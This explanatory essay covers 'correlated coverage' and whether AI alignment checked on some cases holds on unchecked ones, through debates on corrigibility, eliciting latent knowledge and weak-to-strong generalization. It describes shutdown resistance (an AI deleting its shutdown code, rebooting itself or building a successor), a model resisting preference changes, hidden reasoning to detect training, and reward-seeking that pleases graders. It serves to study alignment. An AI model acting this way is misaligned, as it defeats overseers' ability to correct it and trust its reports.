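# Correlated coverage: will an AI that gets checked cases right also get unchecked ones right?

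## What Yudkowsky meant by correlated coverage

Correlated coverage is a term from AI alignment, the effort to build AI that people would be right to switch on. A domain of problems has correlated coverage when an advanced AI that handles many of its problems the way people want will probably handle all of them that way. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who explained it in Arbital's *Correlated coverage*. He thinks that reasoning about facts has this property and that human values lack it. He asks which parts of alignment are enough like factual reasoning that getting many cases right would mean getting the rest right too.

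Arbital, a website that its founders meant as a successor to Wikipedia, ended in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words there, mostly about alignment, and in 2025 the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong moved the public pages to its own site. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates the alignment writing to roughly 2015 to 2017. Yudkowsky's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, a companion to the page on correlated coverage, is dated 9 March 2016, so the idea is probably older than the large language models on which researchers now test it.

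Yudkowsky avoided the words "competent" and "correct" in his definition because they suggest a standard that any sufficiently clever system would arrive at, and he denies that values have one. His measure is what people want. He also wrote about many cases and all cases, whereas a slightly different later version of the question contrasts checked cases, in which people have judged the AI's behaviour, with unchecked cases, in which they have not or cannot.

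### Facts and values

Factual reasoning has what Yudkowsky calls a core, a central principle from which right behaviour across the domain follows, even if no short program expresses it. The core is to start with more confidence in simple hypotheses than in complicated ones (a simplicity prior), then revise the probability of each according to how well it predicted the evidence (Bayesian updating). Natural selection favoured people on the savanna who could tell which plants were poisonous and which rivals were plotting against them. It never selected for skill at physics, but the brains that resulted were later able to find General Relativity.

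Yudkowsky grants that this did not go smoothly. The brain is big and messy, people had to discover the cultural rules of science along the way, and no individual can answer every factual question. He therefore counts a question as "covered" even if humans could answer it only by building a superintelligence. This is generous, since a superintelligence whose answers people can rely on is part of what alignment is supposed to produce.

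Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives a second example, from mathematics. Skill at arithmetic is poor evidence that a system could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But a system that could prove that theorem, the Poincaré conjecture and the independence of the axiom of choice on its own could probably also find Gödel's theorem, without anyone programming in another special case. So the choice of checked cases matters as well as their number. Narrow tricks can solve easy problems, so success on easy problems is weak evidence that a system has the core.

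Yudkowsky holds that values are different because facts and logic cannot settle all their details. He says this of every item on the philosopher William Frankena's well-known list of things worth wanting for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, happiness and truth. He calls the unsettled details Humean degrees of freedom, after David Hume. They are respects in which an AI's values can differ without any error of fact or logic, so someone has to settle them separately. Yudkowsky's *Humean degree of freedom* (2016) gives the example of an AI that has to report any "important" effects of an action. The AI cannot do so from physics alone, because which effects are important depends on what the person asking cares about.

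Suppose an AI decides 1,000 issues the way people want, and those issues involve 12 of the terms in human values. That record fixes 12 degrees of freedom, but if issue 1,001 depends on a 13th term, the record doesn't determine how the AI will decide it.

### An illustration with thirteen features

A toy calculation makes this concrete. It is an illustration and does not come from Arbital. Let an AI score each outcome by adding up 13 features, each multiplied by a weight:

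V(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

The x's describe the outcome, and the w's are weights that represent the AI's values. Suppose x₁₃ = 0 in all 1,000 checked cases, and assume, generously, that the record fixes the first 12 weights exactly. The last term is then w₁₃ × 0 = 0 in every checked case, so any number for w₁₃ fits the record perfectly, and a million more cases with x₁₃ = 0 would not narrow it down.

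The AI now has to choose between two new outcomes. In outcome A, the first 12 terms add up to 3 and x₁₃ = 0. In outcome B, they add up to 4 and x₁₃ = 1. In this example, people care a lot about the 13th feature and give it a weight of −10.

| The AI's w₁₃ | Checked cases it gets right | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (as people want) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 3 | −6 | A |
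| 0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 3 | 4 | B |
| +10 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 3 | 14 | B |

This can happen even if the feature is present in the checked cases. If x₁₃ always equals x₁₂ in those cases, they determine only the sum w₁₂ + w₁₃, and an AI could put all the weight on the wrong feature. One case in which the two features differ would expose the mistake, but someone has to know that x₁₃ matters to think of including such a case.

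If an AI passes 1,000 independent checks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.3% of cases, provided that later cases come from the same distribution as the checked ones. This is because an AI that fails in a fraction p of cases has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing all 1,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. Cases like the choice between A and B come from a different distribution, so this bound doesn't apply to them. An AI with w₁₃ = 0 could pass every check and still fail every such case.

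### Why greater intelligence does not close the gap

Yudkowsky argues that even a sufficiently intelligent AI would have no reason to correct a wrong 13th weight. If a self-improving AI has trouble with General Relativity, loses to humans at poker, or crashes on seeing a picture of a dolphin, it has a motive to fix the fault, because the fault gets in the way of whatever it is trying to do. A weight of zero on the 13th feature does not get in the way of the AI's goals, because it is part of those goals. Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone and would refuse a pill that would make him want to, since he can foresee that people would die. An AI that wants only paperclips would refuse a pill for kindness for the same kind of reason. Gandhi and the AI would each choose to keep the preferences they have, and Yudkowsky calls a property of this kind a reflectively consistent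 degree of freedom.

Besides preferences, Yudkowsky counts decision theories (the rules an agent uses to turn beliefs and preferences into choices) and priors (the probabilities it starts with) among such properties. A Bayesian agent by default wants its successors to share its prior. This somewhat weakens the contrast between facts and values, because a simplicity prior is half of the core that makes factual reasoning work. An agent that starts with a bad enough prior may never correct it by reasoning. Factual reasoning has correlated coverage for agents that start with roughly the right prior, as humans apparently did.

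Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, left a comment under the page. He agreed that these settings will not correct themselves, but he thought designers could either work out the right settings and build them in, or build a system motivated to defer to human judgment, including the judgments people would reach on reflection. He thought deference was significantly more promising, because an AI that defers to people about values already needs the techniques for deferring to them about priors and decision theory. He was also not very convinced by the argument that an AI with imperfect interim settings would lead to catastrophe.

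If Christiano is right, people do not have to settle the 13th weight in advance, since the AI would ask or accept correction. The question of coverage then applies to deference itself. An AI may have deferred in 1,000 checked cases, but whether that is good evidence that it will defer in the next one depends on whether deference has a core.

### Patch resistance

The obvious alternative is to correct each failure as it turns up, but a patch-resistant problem reappears in a new form each time someone fixes one instance of it. Calling a problem patch-resistant is a warning against simple fixes, though the problem may still be solvable. Arbital attributes most alleged cases of patch resistance to two causes.

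One is the AI's own incentives, since an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on. Suppose the programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI, once it can modify itself, deletes the code. They add a penalty of a million points for deleting the function or preventing it from operating, so the AI writes a new function that reboots it after the shutdown. When they penalise operating after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is technically off. Each fix blocks one plan, and the AI's next-best plan is usually similar to the one just blocked.

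The other source is the amount of detail in what people want. Programmers want an AI to do good. In everyday life, doing good goes along with making people happy, and happy people tend to smile, so the programmers build an AI that tries to produce smiles. It proposes to pin people's lips into position. They switch the goal to the brain states that usually lie behind smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes a genetic change that makes the body produce its own opiates. They explain that happiness should come from events that naturally cause it, and it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world. As in the toy calculation, two features rise and fall together in ordinary life but stop doing so when an AI maximizes one of them. The AI in this story never resists its programmers, but it lacks information that they have not managed to give it.

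Early AI researchers had a similar problem. They tried to write down in formal logic that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar, that earthquakes also set off alarms, and that an alarm during an earthquake therefore probably does not mean a burglar. They kept having to add special cases. Causal models, which represent directly what causes what, later captured the whole pattern compactly. This history can also support optimism, since the patching stopped once someone found the right structure. But Arbital holds that human values probably have no comparably simple structure. It also warns that anything programmers had to patch until it worked will probably break after a large capability gain, meaning a rise in an AI's abilities after people trained and checked its behaviour.

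Both stories assume an AI that takes each patch literally and searches for the best plan the patch still allows. Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could treat the patches as evidence instead. A cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owners add the rule "don't break any white vases". It then breaks a blue vase and a red one, and they add more rules. A better robot would work out what the rules have in common. Even the first rule requires some generalizing, because it has to cover white vases in every room and every kind of light. As a harder test, Armstrong asks whether an AI given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people could infer that it should not imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of examples would be enough, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate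 the humans instead.

One reader of the post pointed out that neural networks tend to fit smooth, simple rules before complicated ones, which favours "break no vases" over a catalogue of colours. Another agreed that this helps when the rule people want is simpler than its rivals, but gave an example where it may not be. If people give out rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may well be the simplest rule that fits the data.

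### Three places to look for a core

If values as a whole are hard to patch, alignment researchers can look for narrower properties that have a core and that together make an AI both safe and useful. Yudkowsky named three candidates that he hoped would qualify, but he had not shown that any of them did.

The first is low impact. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. If told to paint all cars pink, it would not release self-replicating machines that keep replicating after every car is painted. The hope is that "large effect" is a much simpler idea than "bad effect", and simple enough for an AI to learn and keep to even if its capabilities increase sharply. But every action changes an enormous number of things, and deciding which changes count as large seems to require human values. Suppose an AI cures cancer and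 spending on cancer research then falls. People regard that side effect as harmless, but it may be impossible to explain why without referring to their values. *Low impact* also says that most of Armstrong's early proposals for measuring impact did not survive criticism.

The second candidate is "Do What I Know I Mean". Such an AI models the person it serves and does what they ask, but avoids any action unless it is fairly sure they would accept the consequences. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* places it in the middle of a scale. At the bottom is an AI with no grasp of human intentions, whose users must veto bad plans, such as one that removes a cancer but kills the patient. At the top is an AI that does what people would have asked for if they were as intelligent as it is. The middle position is appealing because it turns much of the problem of values into the factual question of what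 this person would object to, and Yudkowsky expects coverage on factual questions. However, the AI must still care about the answer, and a good model of human psychology would also help it to deceive. Users may also stop checking an AI that understands them 99% of the time, when safety might require 99.999999%. By the arithmetic above, showing that higher figure from a clean record alone would take about 300 million checked cases.

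The third hope concerns corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its makers correct, change or shut it down, and to help them do so. Arbital's *Corrigibility* requires active help only in a stronger version of the definition, because makers might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown. Under the main definition, a corrigible AI does not interfere with correction, does not deceive or manipulate its operators, does not hide its reasoning from them, and preserves these properties in any system it builds. Patch resistance is a problem for penalties here too. If an AI has a strong incentive to manipulate its operators and is penalized for "manipulation", it will look for ways to get the same result that do not technically count as manipulation.

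Yudkowsky calls the possible core "anapartistic" reasoning, the reasoning of an agent that sincerely wants to let someone else correct it and to leave their safety measures alone. Wanting this does not seem to require getting every detail of human values right. In Arbital's *Correlated coverage* he writes that if an AI gets 100 problems right, then gets the next 1,000 right without further adjustment, and its behaviour appears to flow from this one central idea, "maybe you're done". The 1,000 passes are stronger evidence here than in the toy calculation because the central idea could explain them and would also apply to new cases. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* leaves open whether such a core exists, and a working substitute was slow to arrive. In 2026 *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, still found no goals in the existing literature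 that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and proposed a way to construct them.

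## Can corrigibility be learned from examples?

If corrigibility has a core, an AI might learn it from a manageable number of examples, and its behaviour in other cases would follow from that core. Arbital gives the name "hard problem of corrigibility" to the task of building such an AI. The AI would have to see itself as its programmers see it, as something unfinished that they may have built wrongly and may need to correct. If it calculated that some drastic action was extremely good, it would suspect a design error and ask the programmers before acting.

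Ordinary uncertainty about goals does not make an AI corrigible. An AI with several hypotheses about what it should value can average over them and take the action that scores best. If its designers tell it that the right values depend on facts about the programmers, a sufficiently advanced AI may take the programmers apart to learn those facts, and then go ahead anyway. To be corrigible, it has to allow for the possibility that its whole formula for learning from the programmers is wrong, in which case they would need to watch it and step in.

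This attitude might have a core because it depends so little on human tastes. Aliens building an AI would want it to have the same attitude, and so would an AI building another AI. But Yudkowsky thought it unwise to rely on a learned version alone. If nobody can write the principle down and check it formally, tests on an AI less intelligent than humans cannot show what will happen when a more intelligent one reconsiders the principle. He also wanted separate safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI has no wish to remove, with the learned core as a backup.

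### The basin of attraction

Christiano was more hopeful. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that a roughly corrigible AI would help to repair its own flaws. Most agents want their successors to share their preferences, so an AI with slightly wrong values will pass the error on. A corrigible AI instead wants its successors to share the preferences of its overseer, the person it answers to. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it can still tell that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so it helps to find the error. The next version then starts closer to what the overseer wants. Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this works a broad basin of attraction, and developers only have to start somewhere inside it.

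A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Christiano's, shows what the argument needs. Let e be the gap between the AI's picture of the overseer's preferences and the real ones. Suppose each round of repair removes half the gap and each capability gain adds one unit:

e(next) = e/2 + 1

With repair, a gap of 6 shrinks to 4, then 3, then 2.5, and settles near 2. But if neither the AI nor its overseer can see part of the gap, repair doesn't reduce that part, and it grows from 6 to 7 to 8. Repair also stops if a single error is bad enough to end the AI's cooperation.

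Christiano thought it would be fairly easy to get into the basin, because an AI needs only a crude model of people to predict that they want the off button to work and do not want to be lied to. He also argued that predicting whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a deceptive plan, and that smarter AIs will be better at such predictions. If an AI instead cooperated only because it shared its overseer's long-term goals, he argued, a slight difference in those goals could turn the two into adversaries.

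He did not expect anyone to specify corrigibility in a simple and usable form, and he gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept people could state in advance that would matter for analysing AI systems. He also rejected Yudkowsky's picture of a smarter AI reconsidering the principle, because he expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons rather than be a rule it consults. But he granted that learned corrigibility can fail wherever the learning is unreliable.

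### Two objections from 2018

Christiano's plan for training such an AI was to have an overseer, assisted by copies of the current AI, break hard questions into easier ones. A new AI would learn to produce the combined answers directly, and the cycle would repeat. Each piece had to be small to protect the overseer from manipulative inputs. Wei Dai objected in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that small pieces keep the overseer from using much of what they know. Translators, for example, can't state most of their knowledge of a language as rules, so they can't use much of it if they never see a whole sentence. Dai thought knowing how to help someone while leaving them in control is similar. It takes a model of the person, a guess at what they mean, and a judgment about how to balance their request against their other interests. An overseer who saw only small pieces would take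 requests too literally. The AI could instead learn from other people, but large pieces might corrupt them, and small ones would again limit the knowledge they could use.

Dai gave the example of an AI that secretly hacks a bank when a user asks it to make money, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano called this incompetence. In his sense, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. This definition makes a core of corrigibility more plausible, because an AI needs less tacit knowledge to avoid deliberately undermining its overseer than to serve the overseer well. It also means a corrigible AI can still do a lot of harm by mistake.

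Stuart Armstrong's objection in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) is about how an AI influences people. An ageing billionaire is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The valet would clearly be manipulating him by putting flattering pictures of one nephew on top. But suppose the billionaire wants to give to charity instead, isn't sure what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to educate him. Almost anything the valet says will shape what he comes to value. A list of forbidden tricks is little help if an AI can talk anyone into anything through an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong concluded that the AI must know what an idealized version of the billionaire would value. Learning that means solving most of the problem of human values, and corrigibility adds little once the AI has done so.

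Christiano answered that people can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it admits that it is trying to change their beliefs, they can tell it to stop. If it lies and keeps the lie consistent under further questions, that is a much more blatant failure than borderline persuasion. Dai replied that an honest AI could still have a biased understanding of moral philosophy, so its sincere explanations could persuade people of something wrong. If the AI then defers to the people it has persuaded, the basin itself has moved. Christiano agreed but treated this as a separate, lower-priority problem. So even if corrigibility has a core, that core may cover shutdown and open deception but not how an AI should influence people whose values are still forming.

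### Could labelled examples find the core?

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to the question of coverage in a public exchange later in 2018. Yudkowsky granted that corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values as a whole, but he doubted that training on human-labelled examples would find it. He expected such training to produce an AI that mostly does what the labels imply but departs from them on unusual inputs, much as image classifiers fail on pictures that someone has altered very slightly. An AI that searches hard for good plans keeps producing unusual inputs for itself.

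He also thought that deference is unnatural for a mind. He imagined a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number, acts on this belief even when doing so harms its other goals, and is otherwise competent. Such a mind might have a short description, but training would be unlikely to produce it. Good reasoning keeps leading back to 51 = 3 × 17, so the AI would have to keep avoiding a conclusion that its other abilities support. Almost any goal likewise gives an agent reasons not to defer, and a more intelligent agent will see more of those reasons. Simplicity therefore isn't enough for correlated coverage, because training also has to reach the core and keep the AI there.

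Christiano replied that he was asking how much larger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input while still doing its job well. He was not relying on corrigibility to carry over from one situation to another, and developers would keep training the model on new situations as they arose. The model could make ordinary mistakes but not ones that people couldn't recover from, and it could stay well clear of those. Other systems would search for inputs on which it failed, so that developers found the failures in the laboratory. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is the kind of problem whose solution keeps working as AI grows, and he took Yudkowsky to be at least 90% confident that it isn't.

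This approach mostly avoids relying on correlated coverage, because Christiano wants to turn dangerous unchecked cases into checked ones before they matter. Another participant asked about an AI that spends 99% of its thinking on behaving corrigibly and a hidden 1% on figuring out whether it is still in training. Christiano said that such an AI was never in the basin. Developers would have to expose it by provoking the bad behaviour in training, by proving how it behaves over whole ranges of inputs, or by finding the hidden reasoning inside it. His hope therefore depends on how good those methods become.

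### Reality corrects beliefs

Yudkowsky made his doubts into a general claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that when an AI starts to solve problems far from its training, its abilities will carry over further than its good behaviour. One reason he gave is that an AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training on those errors pushes it towards the truth. But a wrong goal that matches the right one in every training case causes no error that training could correct. He also argued that general intelligence has a fairly simple structure behind it, while alignment has no comparable one.

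Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection trained our ancestors only to pass on their genes. Their descendants' abilities carried over well enough to take them to the Moon, but they also invented contraception, which works against passing on genes. This is only one case, and selection could not quickly correct for contraception, whereas developers can keep retraining an AI. Yudkowsky answers that training has to happen while the AI is too weak to be dangerous, and that a sharp capability gain could then break many safeguards at about the same time.

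Christiano argued the opposite in 2017. What an overseer would object to is a matter of fact, so an AI's wrong predictions about it will conflict with the evidence, and greater intelligence makes the predictions better. If the AI is motivated to act on those predictions, its behaviour improves along with its abilities. This is an advantage of deference over a fixed list of values, but the argument assumes that the AI has this motivation. *AGI Ruin* also points out that human judges make systematic mistakes, so an AI that predicts their approval perfectly will also predict which bad outcomes they would wrongly approve.

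*AGI Ruin* also compares training for corrigibility to teaching an AI arithmetic and then insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had tried to write down an agent that accepts shutdown, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) explains where the attempts failed. Let U₁ score outcomes by how well the AI follows instructions, and U₂ by how cleanly it shuts down. An AI that maximizes U₁ will guard against any button that switches it to U₂. One repair is a combined score:

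V = U₁ if nobody has pressed the button, and U₂ if somebody has

If the AI expects 10 points from carrying on and 6 from shutting down, it will try to keep people from pressing the button. If the numbers are reversed, it will try to frighten them into pressing it. Designers can rescale the scores to be equal, but after the next setback the AI will expect less from carrying on and will want the button pressed. Workshops with mathematicians produced no good solution, which MIRI takes as a sign that real systems will be at least as difficult. That inference is weaker for AIs that do not maximize a fixed score over outcomes, and Christiano had argued that an agent guided by its overseer's short-term preferences is generally an exception.

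### Training for corrigibility alone

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed improving the odds by making corrigibility an AI's only goal, a strategy he named Corrigibility as Singular Target. He shares the hope for a basin of attraction, because a nearly corrigible AI should accept help in becoming more corrigible. But he thinks the hope fails if training mixes in other goals. For example, an AI trained to be equally corrigible and ethical may learn a crude version of ethics and then deceive people to protect it.

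Harms has a similar worry about examples that teach a collection of rules. Suppose a spaceship's AI has taken the life-support system apart when the captain tells it to switch off. An AI that has learned "stop at once when told" as a separate rule might stop and leave the crew to suffocate. One that has learned the core principle would warn the captain and offer to reassemble the system first. Yudkowsky wanted many particular principles alongside the core one, but Harms thinks the particular behaviours should follow from the core principle, because an AI with several top-level goals will trade them off against one another.

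*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) sets out how to train a language model this way, with worked examples of what counts as corrigible. In one, someone tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. This is marked wrong because the AI was pursuing something other than its user's power to correct it. Refusing to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust is marked wrong for the same reason. A purely corrigible AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands, a drawback Harms accepts. The examples use Yudkowsky's word "anapartistic" instead of "corrigible", which language models already associate with ethical reasoning and other distractions.

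Potham and Harms also proposed testing whether corrigibility survives when models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters are trained further for ability. They presented the basin as a hypothesis and reported no results. Harms told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

### When the visible faults run out

Jeremy Gillen criticized the basin picture in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the builders have fixed the leaks and drag they find on the lake, they learn little from more testing there. They need a theory of waves, salt and rust to find the remaining weaknesses. For an AI, the storm corresponds to the time after it has helped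 to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

Gillen lists flaws that could stay hidden until then. An AI might behave well out of habits that it drops once it examines them. Or it might seek the approval of an imagined overseer, but only while it believes the overseer knows more than it does. Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by adding training examples against it. The behaviour goes away, but they cannot tell whether they removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the test. A cooperative AI helps less than Christiano hoped, because it too can only guess how it will change. In the calculation above, this is the part of the gap that grows from 6 to 7 to 8.

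A reader asked why the AI could not notice a problem as it begins and report it while it still wants to help. Gillen agreed that this could happen with gradual changes, such as the AI's growing sense that it knows more than its overseer, but he expected most changes to be sudden, as when a person realizes they no longer endorse a habit. Another reader replied that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with doubts that others could notice, and Gillen accepted this as a decent comparison. His argument against relying on repair alone is strong, but his conclusion that the approach is almost certain to fail depends on how sudden such changes are, which nobody has measured.

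Gillen persuaded Harms on several points. Harms wrote in 2025 that the basin metaphor obscures how two AIs can be almost equally corrigible while working very differently inside. The last step to full corrigibility might require a new design, and a change that large could move the AI out of the basin. He also withdrew his mathematical measure of corrigibility, which rewarded an AI for the difference between a person's prospects and a baseline in which the person's actions match their values. An AI could raise its score by making the baseline terrible, and people would usually get that terrible outcome because their actions usually do match their values. Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, but his mistake supports Yudkowsky's original caution, since it shows that a principle that seems simple can be hard to state correctly.

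### What good behaviour in tests shows

A 2024 experiment found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. A common complaint is that if a model resists retraining, alignment researchers call it dangerous, and if it accepts retraining, they say anyone could turn it evil. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* replies that researchers had been asking since at least 2015 for AIs that do not resist correction, so resistance was the bad result.

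A model that accepts shutdown may not have learned the core of corrigibility. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that a model trained to be corrigible may learn a brittle substitute that looks right in training, and that a model trained on human text may only be playing a corrigible character. Suppose a model with the core passes 99% of independent shutdown tests and a model with a substitute passes 97%. A hundred passes in a row then multiply the odds in favour of the core by (0.99/0.97)¹⁰⁰, or about 8. If the substitute also passes 99%, even a million passes leave the odds unchanged. Accepting shutdown is therefore evidence of the core to the extent that the tests would catch a substitute, and tests that resemble the training examples are the least likely to catch one.

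To study how training carries over to new situations, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. This supports the worry that examples alone do not determine what a model learns, but it also suggests that explaining the principle behind the examples can help.

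The effect has limits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that training one model on documents about well-behaved AIs, rather than badly behaved ones, made no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests. These studies looked at values and good behaviour in general. Researchers tested corrigibility more directly with a method they proposed for constructing corrigible goals. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block an update to its goals without losing any reward, and it receives that predicted amount when it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by resisting. In two experiments in gridworlds, which are very simple simulated environments, agents learned such goals and behaved as intended. The method changes what the agent gains from resisting, so its success does not show that labelled examples of deference would be enough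 to teach corrigibility.

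## When only some answers can be checked: honesty or pleasing the checker

An AI with a perfect record on checked cases may be doing what people want, or it may be doing whatever its checkers will approve. As long as the checkers make no mistakes, both produce the same answers in those cases. This is a harder problem than the missing weight in the example with thirteen features, because "do what the checker will approve" is itself a core. It applies to every case that someone can check, including new ones, so an AI following it could reliably behave well until it reaches cases that nobody can judge.

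### A vault and its camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem with an example in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a proposed series of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. People judge the video because the actions are often too complicated for them to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake will look as good to them as one that keeps the diamond safe.

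The predictor must represent the swap in some form to predict what the camera will show. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people cannot judge.

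Training could produce a reporter that Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. It finds the facts in the predictor's model of the world and puts them into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. But training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

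| Case | Can people judge it? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, simple plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Yes | No | No |
| Diamond replaced by a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, so both reporters get perfect scores if the labels are correct. But people supply the labels, so any mistakes give the human simulator a slight advantage. If they mislabel one case in 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 999.

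Harder training cases help, but they may train the reporter to imitate human judgment better rather than to report what the AI knows. Suppose a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the case truthfully. The camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong. A reporter that checks for all 100 weaknesses gets every such case right, but it would still miss a trick that no human could think of.

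Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. One option is to penalise complexity, but this can stop working as the predictor becomes more complicated. The direct translator only needs to define human concepts in the predictor's terms, but those definitions can get longer as the predictor grows more complicated, while the human simulator's model of how people reason is large but fixed in size. Suppose, for example, that the human simulator always takes 1,000 units to describe, and the direct translator takes 10 units for each layer of detail between human concepts and the predictor's. The penalty favours the direct translator at 50 layers, when it takes 500 units, but favours the human simulator at 200 layers, when the direct translator takes 2,000.

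A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. They were more hopeful about this penalty because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They left open whether some clever set of training cases would make this advantage decisive.

They rejected any strategy that fails in even one plausible case, so none of this shows that training usually produces a human simulator. They also thought direct translation might be the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

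### The Center's later work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works on a more general way of predicting behaviour without relying on checked cases. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one staff member's view, describes a plan to use facts about the algorithm a model has learned to estimate how often the model will behave catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate, without needing to have seen a catastrophe. The guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, so the plan does not take correlated coverage for granted.

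An example from number theory shows the difference. Every number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, a total of 40. If they treat these as a representative sample, they will estimate the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. The Center's kind of estimate starts by presuming that the scores average zero and that knowing one score doesn't help predict another. The checked scores then add 40 to the total and the unchecked ones are presumed to add nothing, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the presumption is wrong, someone has to find the structure that makes it wrong and add it to the calculation.

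The Center has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling. But it is accurate on average over random settings of the network's weights, and training produces settings far from random. The staff member writes that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to describe the structure in a trained network and use it in an estimate. A tool for noticing when an output looks good for the wrong reasons would be close to what the vault needs. Most of the work on such a tool is on hold, and the staff member doubts that anyone at the Center can yet explain how it would work.

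### Strong students with weak teachers

An early experiment on a related problem used a weak AI in place of the human checker. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked what happens when a model learns from a teacher less capable than itself. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

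performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it. A student that used the labels to work out which task to do, and then did the task with its full ability, would recover all of it.

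The results depended on the task. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also trained it to be confident in its own answers even where they conflicted with the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered little when the teacher was much weaker. They recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. That result is discouraging for alignment, because developers use models of human preferences to train other models.

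A weak model is an imperfect stand-in for a person in two ways, and both suggest that the experiment made the problem look easier than it is. First, the large model had already been trained on a great deal of human text, including examples of people doing similar tasks, so the weak model's labels may only have brought out abilities it had learned by imitation. Human text contains no such examples for tasks beyond human ability. Second, a large model may copy human mistakes more easily than a weak model's mistakes, because human mistakes are common in its training text. The experiment also measured accuracy, which doesn't establish honesty, since a model can be accurate because it gives the answers it predicts a grader will reward.

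### Does the model follow the developer or the grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested that possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They studied models during reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automatic program, scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that, whether or not its developers want the same thing. In one transcript, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggests that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

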